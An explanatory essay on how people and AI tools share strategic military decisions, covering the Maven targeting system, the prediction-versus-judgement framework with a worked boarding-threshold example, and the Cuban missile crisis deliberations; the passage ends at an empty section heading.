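# How People and Automated Systems Share Decisions in Security Policy

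## Strategic decisions and the automated tools used in them

A strategic decision is a choice about a state's security aims, or about whether and how far to use force or threats to reach them. Examples include going to war, imposing a blockade and offering a ceasefire. Heads of government make these choices with ministers and senior officers, based on intelligence, forecasts and plans that large staffs prepare for them. Software does a growing share of that staff work, including detecting vehicles in satellite images, estimating what a rival may do next, drafting plans and ranking the weapons that could hit a target.

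### Who decides what

Military writers usually sort decisions into levels by their importance and by who may make them. Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran that began in February 2026, provides an example of each level. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) describes the campaign from the perspective of the officer in charge of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East.

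At the political level, the decision is whether to fight at all. Central Command began the operation at the direction of the President, who also ordered the blockade of Iranian ports. In a democracy, elected leaders normally make such decisions.

At the strategic level, a defence minister and the head of government normally turn the political aim into military objectives, on the advice of senior commanders. Cooper describes part of his job as giving the President and the Secretary of War "a range of options". In Iran the objective was to destroy the country's means of projecting power, which meant its missiles, navy and air defences and the factories that supplied them. A campaign to occupy territory would have been a different strategic choice.

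Operational decisions arrange forces across a region over days or weeks. Cooper's example is an air-defence cell at al-Udeid Air Base in Qatar, which links the operations centres of the United States and its partners. The regional commander and staff decide how to distribute the available air defences among bases and cities.

Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether a Patriot missile battery fires at a drone on its radar. The battery's own officers make that decision under rules of engagement, which are orders that state when and how troops may use force.

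Strategic decisions, as defined above, belong to the top two levels, but the levels affect each other. Staffs further down discard many options before a president sees three, and one tactical mistake can change the politics of a war. A tool used only at the lower levels can therefore still affect strategic decisions.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of tool applies fixed rules, raising an alarm or taking an action when measurements meet conditions that engineers set beforehand. A warship's close-in gun in automatic mode, for example, fires if an object's speed and heading, as measured by radar, fit the profile of an incoming missile. Anyone with the specification can predict what the machine will do with a given reading, but the reading may not mean what the engineers assumed. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko signalled the launch of five American missiles. According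 to Arab News, sunlight reflecting off clouds had set it off, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report a confirmed strike because he reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles or more.

Machine-learning classifiers and forecasters take in images, signals or records of past events and produce a label or a probability, such as that a shape is a truck or that there is a one-in-five chance a certain unit will move this week. The system derives its rule from past examples, such as drone footage in which people have marked the vehicles, instead of having a person write it. Its performance therefore depends on how closely new data resemble those examples. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports from interviews that soldiers working with the Pentagon's image-recognition software noticed it got worse when the weather changed and had to go back to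 the developers for a fix.

Language models take in text, and increasingly images and the output of other software, and produce text such as a summary of fifty reports, a draft order or an opinion on what an adversary intends. A single model can do all of these because developers train it on web pages, books and code rather than for one task. This range also makes its work harder to check. Someone can find out whether the shape in a picture is a truck, but there is no single correct plan to compare a draft against. Two competent officers may each reject the other's plan, and a bad plan can read as smoothly as a good one.

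### Support, delegation and the loop

Any of these tools can be used for decision support or under delegation. In decision support, the system informs or recommends, and a person formally decides. Under delegation, the system acts within limits that people set beforehand, and nobody approves each action. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, while a human *on the loop* watches and can intervene. The ship's gun in automatic mode operates under delegation, with the crew on the loop. A program that lists targets for an officer to approve provides decision support, with the officer in the loop.

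These terms describe the formal arrangement but indicate little about how much the person contributes. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an opinion essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that authority should move between these positions as conditions change. People should be in the loop where the danger is escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict) and on the loop where speed matters more. She adds a further position, *near the loop*, for people who influence how the machine frames a problem and what thresholds it applies. This addition is useful because whoever sets the threshold decides what reaches the approving officer. Annett also counts the ability to narrow an adversary's choices by filtering information and sequencing options as a source of military power, but the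 same filtering narrows the choices of one's own commander.

American legislators have started to treat decision support as needing its own controls. A House Armed Services subcommittee's definition, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, covers systems for operational planning, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending engagements, none of which involves firing a weapon.

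### The Maven Smart System, from sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines all three kinds of tool. It uses fixed rules to decide which users may see which data, classifiers to find objects in images, and language models to answer questions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to label drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, while the Smart System is the interface that displays the programme's products together.

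The most detailed public explanation of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It describes analysts with more data than they could handle. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

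In outline, the process starts with data from drones, satellites, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The detection appears on a shared map with friendly forces and civilian populations. Staff once had to gather this information from disconnected systems and sometimes from printouts. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

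Probasco, who studied the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, adds a step in which the chain of command approves the request. The soldiers in her account also practised filtering the candidates down to lawful targets and ranking those by priority, neither of which the yellow boxes can do.

The classifier and the ranking algorithm have narrow uses. The classifier predicts, in the sense of filling in missing information, such as whether an object is a missile launcher, and the ranking algorithm works out which aircraft can reach it first. The language models have broader uses. Palantir connects them to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, whose assistants answer questions in ordinary language and work through documents that users upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help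 analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, the alternative plans that staff prepare and compare for a commander. Operational planners do this work, and strategic advisers do similar work.

Most of the evidence for Maven's value concerns speed. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in exercises to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if the work were split evenly. CSIS concludes that the software speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures for targets, staff and time saved and none for mistakes.

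An early case suggests why mistakes matter even when a person gives the order. In 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. The commander was formally in the loop, but the decision concerned a vehicle that the software had picked out. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the incident and notes that the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm.

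### What is public about its use in 2026

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's report from a conference of defence officials, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. He had given Congress a similar figure in May (Stanley, 2026). All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, now use the system, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budget data. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line. His memo makes AI-enabled decision-making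 the "cornerstone" of the plan to connect American sensors, weapons and commanders in one network (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026).

The meaning of the number 13,000 is much less clear. A system that "helped" with a strike could have found the target or only stored the damage report afterwards. Cooper counts more than 13,500 strikes over the same 38 days, and his account of the campaign to Congress does not mention Maven. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* observed that Cooper praised advanced AI tools in a video he released during the war but named none. According to Shabibi, the government keeps secret how many earlier strikes Maven's algorithms assisted. It has not disclosed whether AI had any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, which Arab News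 reports killed at least 168 people.

The use of language models is even harder to trace. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon used AI most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning for Iran, but their statement covers all AI tools, not only language models. Anthropic's model Claude has supplied Maven's language functions, and Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the national-security uses of its models. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the Pentagon has not publicly outlined the full range of uses. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. CSIS could not establish whose model would replace Claude in Maven.

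The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites unconfirmed reports that AI has recommended and located targets in Iran, ranked them by importance and evaluated whether striking them was legal. If the reports are accurate, software has been used for the two tasks that the soldiers in Probasco's study practised after the detections came in. Ranking targets by importance depends on the aims of the war as well as on sensor data.

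Official assurances concern the final targeting decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper said in his video. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Both statements may well be true, but they leave open how long reviewers look at a recommendation, how often they reject one, and whether they ever see the lowest-ranked options. The present arrangement also may not last. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven, as a permanent programme, could, in theory, change from a source of targets for people to review into a platform from which the military does its targeting directly. The Pentagon declined to tell the publication whether it intends Maven to be the centre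 of its command network.

Before a commander gives final approval, a person or a program has already collected the data, interpreted them, decided which targets are worth striking and what losses are acceptable, and chosen which plans to present. The argument for keeping people in some of these steps is that machines still do them badly, and it weakens as machines improve. For the other steps, the argument is that software has no standing to choose on a state's behalf, however accurate its forecasts become. The remaining question is which steps a government can hand over to machines, and which of these two arguments justifies keeping people in the others.

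## Prediction and judgement as separate parts of a decision

Economics offers one way to sort those steps. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described recent AI as a fall in the price of prediction. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the label on a satellite image. Goldfarb then worked with the political scientist Jon Lindsay to apply the idea to war. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a short essay for the Brookings Institution, they argue that armed forces that use more AI will depend more on people. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) is the full-length version, published in the journal *International Security*.

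### Data, prediction, judgement, action

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. For example, a navy enforcing an arms embargo may have to decide whether to board a passing cargo ship. Its data are radar tracks, port records and the ship's own position signals. An analyst or a program uses these to predict how likely it is that the ship carries weapons. Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgement as specifying payoffs, so someone has to say how bad it would be to board an innocent ship and how bad to let a guilty one go. The action is sending the boarding party. The four parts match the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making devised by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that in a real headquarters all four go on at once and feed back into each other.

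People usually predict and judge together, without noticing that the two are separate. In *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of the economists' book for The Strategy Bridge, US Air Force officer Steven Fino notes that the difference becomes visible once a machine does the predicting. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecasting system can supply the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much the owner minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella.

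The economic argument is that when a good gets cheaper, people buy more of it and more of whatever they use with it. If bread gets cheaper, for example, they also buy more butter. If machines make predictions cheaper, organisations will make many more of them, and each time someone will have to judge what the outcomes are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay see the same pattern in military history. Machines took over movement and firepower in the industrial era, and later much of data collection, and each time human work moved to another part of the loop. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces hit precise targets, but those forces needed more complex command arrangements and better educated staffs to use them.

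### The boarding threshold

Decision theory gives this division a mathematical form. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the payoffs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the navy takes action *a*, and u(o) is the payoff of *o*. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. A forecasting system helps estimate the probabilities, while judgement, as Goldfarb and Lindsay define it, supplies the payoffs.

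Now let *p* be the probability that the ship carries illicit cargo. Wrongly boarding an innocent ship costs C, wrongly letting a guilty one pass costs M, and correct choices cost nothing. Then:

EU(board) = −(1 − p) × C

EU(let pass) = −p × M

Boarding is better when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + M)

A government that considers the two mistakes equally bad (C = M) has a threshold of 0.5. A government that considers a wrongful boarding nine times as bad (C = 9M), perhaps because the ship flies the flag of a nuclear-armed state, has a threshold of 0.9. Suppose M = 1 and both governments receive the same forecast, p = 0.8. For the first, the expected loss is 0.2 from boarding and 0.8 from holding off, so it boards. For the second, the expected loss is 1.8 from boarding and 0.8 from holding off, so it lets the ship go. Neither government has misread the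 evidence, and improving the forecasting model would not determine which ratio of C to M they should use.

The example also tests the claim that better prediction raises the value of judgement. Suppose the navy knows only that one ship in ten on this route carries weapons. Then *p* is 0.1 for every ship, both governments let them all through, and the ratio makes no difference. A better system gives one ship a probability of 0.05, another 0.7 and another 0.95. The ratio now determines what happens to every ship with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, so the payoffs matter more than they did, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. But if the system improved until every forecast was 0 or 1, the two governments would agree about every ship and the ratio would again make no difference.

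That last result assumes that correct choices have no harmful consequences. If the flag state retaliates even when the navy finds weapons, a government that fears the retaliation more than the shipment will not board at p = 1, while a bolder government will. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, make the same point with a mission that is certain to succeed and certain to kill the pilot, which commanders can still struggle to decide whether to order. The economic argument therefore holds where forecasts are imperfect, and also where people would disagree about an outcome they could foresee exactly. It fails for tasks in which everyone agrees on what counts as success and only the facts are missing, because good enough prediction does replace people there.

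DeWees and his co-authors, all three Air Force officers, divide a choice slightly differently, into four steps: listing the alternatives, listing the possible results of each, estimating the probabilities and making the value trade-off. They would give the first three steps to algorithms, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth for people. They say that people's probability estimates rely on whatever examples come easily to mind, and that most people cannot correctly combine even two conditional probabilities.

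Their list includes coming up with options, a step that Goldfarb and Lindsay leave out. The example above gave the navy two options, but a real navy could also shadow the ship, ask the flag state for consent or wait for the next port. A navy that compares expected utilities can choose only among the options someone has listed. Coming up with those options is separate from both prediction and setting payoffs, and the staff or program that does it can affect the outcome as much as whoever supplies *p*.

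### Which military tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the usefulness of AI for a task to depend on how much good data exists and how hard the judgement is. They combine these two factors in a table with one military example in each cell.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
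| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

Logistics and administration suit machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already standardised the records and the goals. Georgia Tech's 2022 account of the research gives the mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks as a civilian equivalent. The routes are known, the traffic data are good, and the trucks need little human attention unless something blocks the road.

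Targeting errors occur in tasks with a clear goal and poor data. A machine instructed to destroy missile launchers, for example, may attack a school bus or a friendly vehicle because its information is wrong. The Soviet warning system that mistook sunlight for missiles also had a clear goal and poor data. This combination is the most dangerous in the table because a clear goal tempts an organisation to automate.

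In intelligence and planning, sensors and reporting systems produce more material than staff can read, but what counts as relevant changes with the mission. People can use AI for this work if they put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing it. Most of what language models do inside Maven is work of this kind.

Strategy and command involve both rare events and disputed aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard defining objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement, as the supreme act of judgement, and they consider AI of little help with it.

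The table is useful as a first sort, but tasks can move between cells. When the weather changed, soldiers using Maven suddenly went from plentiful data to sparse data and saw its image recognition get worse, even though their software and orders were the same. The label "human-machine teaming" also doesn't specify who does what within the team, and the newest tools are increasingly used for tasks in that cell.

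Lindsay later used a more detailed test, comparing war with eight conditions for successful machine learning that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, and clear feedback on clear goals. It should not need long reasoning from common sense, detailed explanations or physical dexterity. It should tolerate some error, and it should not change quickly. In Lindsay's view, tolerance for error is the only condition that war meets at all easily, and hostage rescues and nuclear operations do not meet even that one.

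Some of these conditions are more dated than others. The one about long reasoning and background knowledge described the software of 2017, but language models now write multi-step arguments that draw on knowledge from many fields. Dexterity hardly matters for a strategic decision. But wars are still rare, enemies still change their methods, and governments still disagree about what they want from a war, and better software does not change any of this. The need for an explanation comes from commanders' duty to justify their orders.

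### Who does the judging

If a government can specify its judgement in advance, it can apply one decision to thousands of cases. In the boarding example, the defence ministry would set the threshold at 0.9 on every ship, and captains would no longer decide whether to board. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that judgement that can be specified in advance encourages organisations to concentrate authority at the top.

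Other cases vary too much for anyone to settle them beforehand, so a person who can see the details has to judge each one after the prediction is made. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, which a developer could write into the software. With diabetes or depression, the treatment depends on the patient, so the doctor has to decide after seeing the prediction. A captain who finds two hundred migrants on the suspect ship's deck also has to make a judgement, because the ministry did not have them in mind when it chose C.

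Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most cases in war to be of this second sort, and therefore expect judgement to spread through the ranks. The US Marine general Charles Krulak had already written of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose conduct on one street can have political consequences for the whole campaign. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that, with AI, the corporal must also assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and reprogram the system when it fails. They also expect politicians to get more involved in tactics and soldiers in politics, with more people able to block any given decision.

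DeWees and colleagues seem at first to say the opposite, that stating values in advance *decentralises* command. In their example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and subtracts 500 for each fighter lost. Sinking one carrier without loss then scores 1,000 points, and so does sinking two carriers and losing two fighters (2,000 − 1,000). If she strongly prefers one of these results, the points do not match her values and she should change them. Once the points are right, subordinates and even machines can act on them when she is out of reach.

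The two accounts are compatible. The commander at the top sets the values, and many people and machines lower down carry them out. They differ on how often a commander can write her values down. The points scheme treats losing a second fighter as no worse than losing the first, which is false for a carrier group that has only two left. The commander would need another rule for that case, and others for allied aircraft and for pilots over enemy territory. (Staffs have similar trouble when they weight criteria for comparing plans.) Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for leaving the decision to the person on the spot is stronger when a mission has more of these exceptions.

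Even where a task suits dispersed judgement, technology may draw decisions up to senior officers. James Johnson, a scholar of strategy at the University of Aberdeen, raises the prospect of "tactical generals" in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). A general with live video and machine analysis of a single street will be tempted to direct the fighting there. In a summary of the article for CSIS, Johnson adds that junior officers under such generals would get little practice in making decisions, and would be unprepared if an enemy jammed the link to headquarters.

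### What an enemy would attack

An enemy that knows how the navy decides can get a shipment through in two ways. It can lower *p* by forging port records or broadcasting a false position, or it can raise C by taking passengers on board or registering the ship in a country that the navy's government does not want to offend. If C = M and the forecast is 0.8, the navy boards. If the passengers make a wrongful boarding nine times as bad as a missed shipment, the navy does not board on the same forecast, even though the enemy has not deceived any sensors.

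Goldfarb and Lindsay expect attacks on both data and judgement to become more common. Adversaries will attack data by feeding false information into AI systems or by adopting tactics unlike anything in the training examples. In a small demonstration described in The Strategy Bridge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a few pixels in a picture of four machine guns, and one of Google's recognition tools labelled it a helicopter. A person would not have seen the change. Adversaries will attack judgement by spreading disinformation, presenting targets that are morally hard to strike, and trying to divide an alliance or a public over what the war is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay infer that wars with AI could become longer and less decisive, whereas many people expect them to be very fast.

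This inference is weaker than the rest of their account. It assumes that the defender's adaptation will roughly cancel the attacker's gain in speed, but the Brookings essay gives no evidence of how large either effect is. Enemies also attacked political will long before AI existed, as the essay concedes, so it is hard to say what AI adds. The pace of American strikes in Iran does not settle whether the inference is right, because it does not show whether hitting the targets was decisive.

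### Two meanings of judgement

The most serious difficulty in the account is that it uses "judgement" in two senses. In the Brookings essay, the word officially means setting payoffs, which is a value judgement about how good or bad each outcome would be and for whom. But the essay also relies on human judgement to notice when the environment has changed so much that the data are no longer relevant. This is an interpretive judgement, which means making sense of an unclear situation, including whether the data and categories in use still fit it. Lindsay told Georgia Tech that war demands "human sense-making" and moral decisions, and a year later he widened judgement to include meaning and care as well as value and preference.

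The boarding example shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose the ship carries machine tools that could make either tractor parts or artillery shells. Someone has to decide whether the tools count as illicit cargo before anyone can estimate *p*. The prediction therefore depends on interpretation, and a captain who controls C and M may already have lost control of the decision.

Conflict forecasts also depend on a judgement about which events count as crises. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that about a quarter of international crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third led to minor clashes, another quarter led to serious clashes, and 17 percent became full-scale wars. The data set leaves out hostile speeches and border incidents that came to nothing. A forecaster who counted all of those as crises would get a far lower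 rate of war from the same history. So an adviser who tells a president that there is a 17 percent chance of war has already judged the current dispute serious enough to belong in the data set.

The case for keeping people in charge differs between the two meanings. An interpretation can be wrong about the world, and events sometimes show that it was, so machines can get better at interpreting and people have no guaranteed lead. A program can raise a warning when new images do not resemble the ones it learned from. A language model can read the ship's papers and suggest three innocent explanations for a detour faster than a tired watch officer would. Human organisations are not especially good at this work. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, observes that military staff procedures are effective at producing action but less effective at revising how the staff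 sees a changing situation.

In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska makes a related complaint about an article in which Dariusz Jemielniak argues that AI erodes the rationality of organisations. She argues that it compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. Some of that criticism also applies to Goldfarb and Lindsay. They refer to the large psychological literature on how badly people judge under pressure, but mainly to explain why judgement is hard. They seldom ask whether a machine's interpretation, even if poor, might be better than a person's.

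The governments with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 differed in their value judgements, not over any fact that a better model could settle. A machine could propose a ratio of C to M, and might defend it well, but the state whose sailors and reputation are at risk has to adopt the ratio as its own. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" both for setting payoffs and for reading a confusing situation. The argument that people must set the payoffs is lasting, but the argument that they read confusing situations better is temporary, and using one word for both makes the second argument seem stronger than it is.

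### Johnson's objection

Johnson doubts that prediction and judgement will stay separate in practice. He expects them to merge into a "blurred human-machine decision-making continuum", in which nobody can say where the machine's analysis stopped and the human decision began. The causes he gives include cognitive bias, the politicisation of intelligence, bureaucratic inertia and the fear of moving second. He accepts that training and war games could in principle keep the two apart, but thinks these pressures will gradually erode the separation.

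*The Triage Trap* (2026), an essay by the analyst Eli Talbert, opens with a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures. The aircraft have a few minutes of fuel left, and the AI highlights one building. The highlight is formally a prediction, but it leaves the people watching to decide only whether to strike that building. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise describes AI as moving parts of judgement deeper into the system, even where a person still decides.

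Johnson also makes a theoretical argument that bears directly on the four-part scheme. Goldfarb and Lindsay match prediction with "orient", the second step of Boyd's loop, but Johnson points out that Boyd meant much more by the term. For Boyd, orientation included culture, past experience and new information, and it shaped what a person observed, decided and did. On this reading, a machine that fills in missing data does a small part of orienting, and the larger part is what this section has called interpretive judgement. Johnson is right about Boyd, and the four-part scheme would be clearer with a separate place for interpretation.

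The blurring does not make the distinction useless, because one can often recover the judgement from the machine's output. If a system shows the probability itself, the officer can apply the state's own threshold. If it shows only an alert or a coloured box, someone has already built a threshold *t* into it, and rearranging the boarding formula gives the payoffs that the threshold implies:

C / M = t / (1 − t)

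An alert threshold of 0.8 suits a state that considers a wrongful boarding four times as bad as a missed shipment, but the engineer who chose it may only have wanted fewer false alarms. A ministry that asked for the threshold could check whether it agreed with that weighting. Johnson has shown why organisations will tend not to ask, though this is more a criticism of how they use such systems than of the distinction between prediction and judgement.

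His other claims need more caution. He argues that AI cannot effectively or safely complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. Part of his reason is that machines generalise from data, whereas people can also infer the best explanation of something new. He published this in July 2022, when the typical example of military AI was an image classifier. Language models now routinely propose explanations for unfamiliar situations, though how often those explanations are right is an open question. His questions about when a state should accept losses or make peace do not depend on the technology in the same way, because they are questions of value.

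### Whether language models still only predict

In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Lindsay still held that AI automates only one part of the decision cycle, because programs that generate text, code and images also rely on statistical prediction. In his view, judgement remains a "consummately human task". He had been less certain the year before, when he asked in the Georgia Tech interview when machines would take over judgement, or whether some parts of it could never be automated.

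"Prediction" still describes how the models of 2025 and 2026 work. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing, and it produces its answers one fragment at a time. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers or on rewards for completing tasks. This later stage introduces payoffs, because the raters and the designers of the rewards decide which answers count as good. *Prediction Machines* foresaw a profession of "reward function engineers", people who understand both an organisation's objectives and what its machines can do, and Fino expected military planners to fill the role. With a commercial language model, the developer's staff do much of that work without having seen the navy's orders.

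The output has changed as well. An image classifier gives a label with a probability. A language model that an officer asks about the cargo ship may answer only that the navy should board it. That answer depends on an estimate of *p* and a ratio of C to M, but it shows neither. The computer scientist David Parkes anticipated this change when he argued that decisions, unlike predictions, have consequences (Wladawsky-Berger, 2020). Software that recommends an action, or acts on its own recommendation, performs a task that the four-part scheme assigns to people.

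Staff can undo some of this by asking only for the probability that the ship carries weapons, with the reasons for it, and applying their own threshold. They can also check recommendations they have already received. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, argues that every policy prescription includes claims about future consequences and is to that extent a prediction. For example, "Blockade the port" implies that the blockade will hold and that the other side will give way before one's own coalition does. Staff can write these claims down and later compare them with what happened, while ministers decide how much the result is worth.

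Language models also complicate the data side of the table. The economists assumed that a system needs examples of its particular task, and Fino remarked that a program trained to play Go would crash if asked to play tic-tac-toe. A language model, however, will discuss the blockade of a strait that nobody has ever blockaded. It can answer when data are sparse, but nobody can then find out how often answers of that kind are correct. This is arguably worse than a crash, which at least shows that the program cannot do the task.

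If a machine can predict anything, it might predict the judgement itself, which would remove the division between prediction and judgement. *Prediction Machines* treats driving this way, reducing the car's task to the question "What would a human do?" Fino finds that too simple, because the answer depends on the situation on the road. There are at least millions of hours of human driving to learn from, but a head of government may face the choice to board a rival's ship only once in a career, and may not know what they would decide until that day.

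Suppose a model trained on a cabinet's speeches and minutes could nonetheless predict accurately which ratio of C to M its members would choose. That would help staff prepare options. The prediction would still be a forecast about the cabinet, like a forecast about the ship, and the ministers could read it and decide otherwise.

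## Where political values enter a strategic decision

In the boarding example, the government expressed its values as a single ratio, C to M, which the navy applied once it had a forecast. By then someone had already set the aim of enforcing the embargo, decided to look for weapons, and narrowed the options to boarding the ship or letting it pass. Political values are views about what a state should want and whose interests count. Officials draw on them at five points in a strategic decision: when they name the problem and the aim, choose what to measure, decide how much evidence is enough, list the options, and weigh outcomes that fall on different people.

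Outsiders tend to see only the last of these five points as "the decision". This matters when software does the earlier work, because a leader who makes only the final choice may control that point and inherit the results of the other four. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect existing AI tools to contribute directly to decisions on whether to go to war, through either automated self-defence or decision-support systems.

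### The White House tapes of October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The missiles had a range of about 1,100 miles and could carry nuclear warheads. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October, debated for days with a small group of advisers, and chose a naval blockade. The turning point came on 27 October, according to Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*. Kennedy's government publicly agreed to end the blockade and not to attack Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles, and secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

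Kennedy taped the meetings. Welch and Blight write in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else in the room knew, except possibly his brother Robert, the Attorney General. The tapes are therefore unusually candid evidence of how a government decides. They are also hard to hear. According to the foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), all transcripts are "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation", and in places the transcribers could only guess who was talking.

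Many of the disputes were about facts. In the evening meeting of 16 October, transcribed in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that a large air strike would probably set off a Cuban uprising and draw in American troops. Edwin Martin of the State Department thought Cubans would stay at home. Some State Department analysts considered the deployment a low-risk move for Moscow, while Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador there, believed the Soviets were taking a real risk. Intelligence estimators had predicted that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not put such missiles in Cuba. The CIA director, John McCone, had disagreed because he could not see why else Moscow was building up Cuba's air defences so heavily.

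Better prediction could have settled or narrowed each of these disputes. It would have done less to resolve the disagreements among people who had seen the same photographs and accepted what they showed.

### Naming the problem and the aim

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked that evening how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, the same question, and they had answered "substantially". His own answer was "not at all". General Maxwell Taylor, the Chiefs' chairman, granted that these were only a few more missiles aimed at the United States, but he thought they would reinforce a Soviet strike. Kennedy remarked that the Soviets could already blow the country up. The two sides disagreed more about whether extra destructive power matters once an enemy has enough than about the missiles themselves.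 McNamara still held his view in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986* (1986).

If the balance had not changed, McNamara needed another reason to act. Kennedy had said publicly that the United States would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack it, so McNamara called this "a domestic, political problem". On 18 October, in a meeting transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), he also cited the unity of the Western alliance and Khrushchev's future conduct. Kennedy half regretted his warning and said he should have announced the month before that "we don't care". But since he had drawn a line, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

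In the first morning's meeting, also transcribed by the John F. Kennedy Library, Secretary of State Dean Rusk distinguished eliminating the missile base from the larger aim of using the occasion to eliminate "the Cuban problem" altogether.

Each description of the problem leads to a different policy. If the problem is the military balance and McNamara is right about it, the government does not need to act. If the problem is that Moscow ignored a public warning, some visible response is necessary, and a blockade might be enough. If the problem is Fidel Castro's government, the only solution is to overthrow it. Kennedy could not have determined from photographs which of these problems he faced. Someone who instructs a planning program to "remove the missiles" has already decided what the problem is.

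### Choosing what to measure

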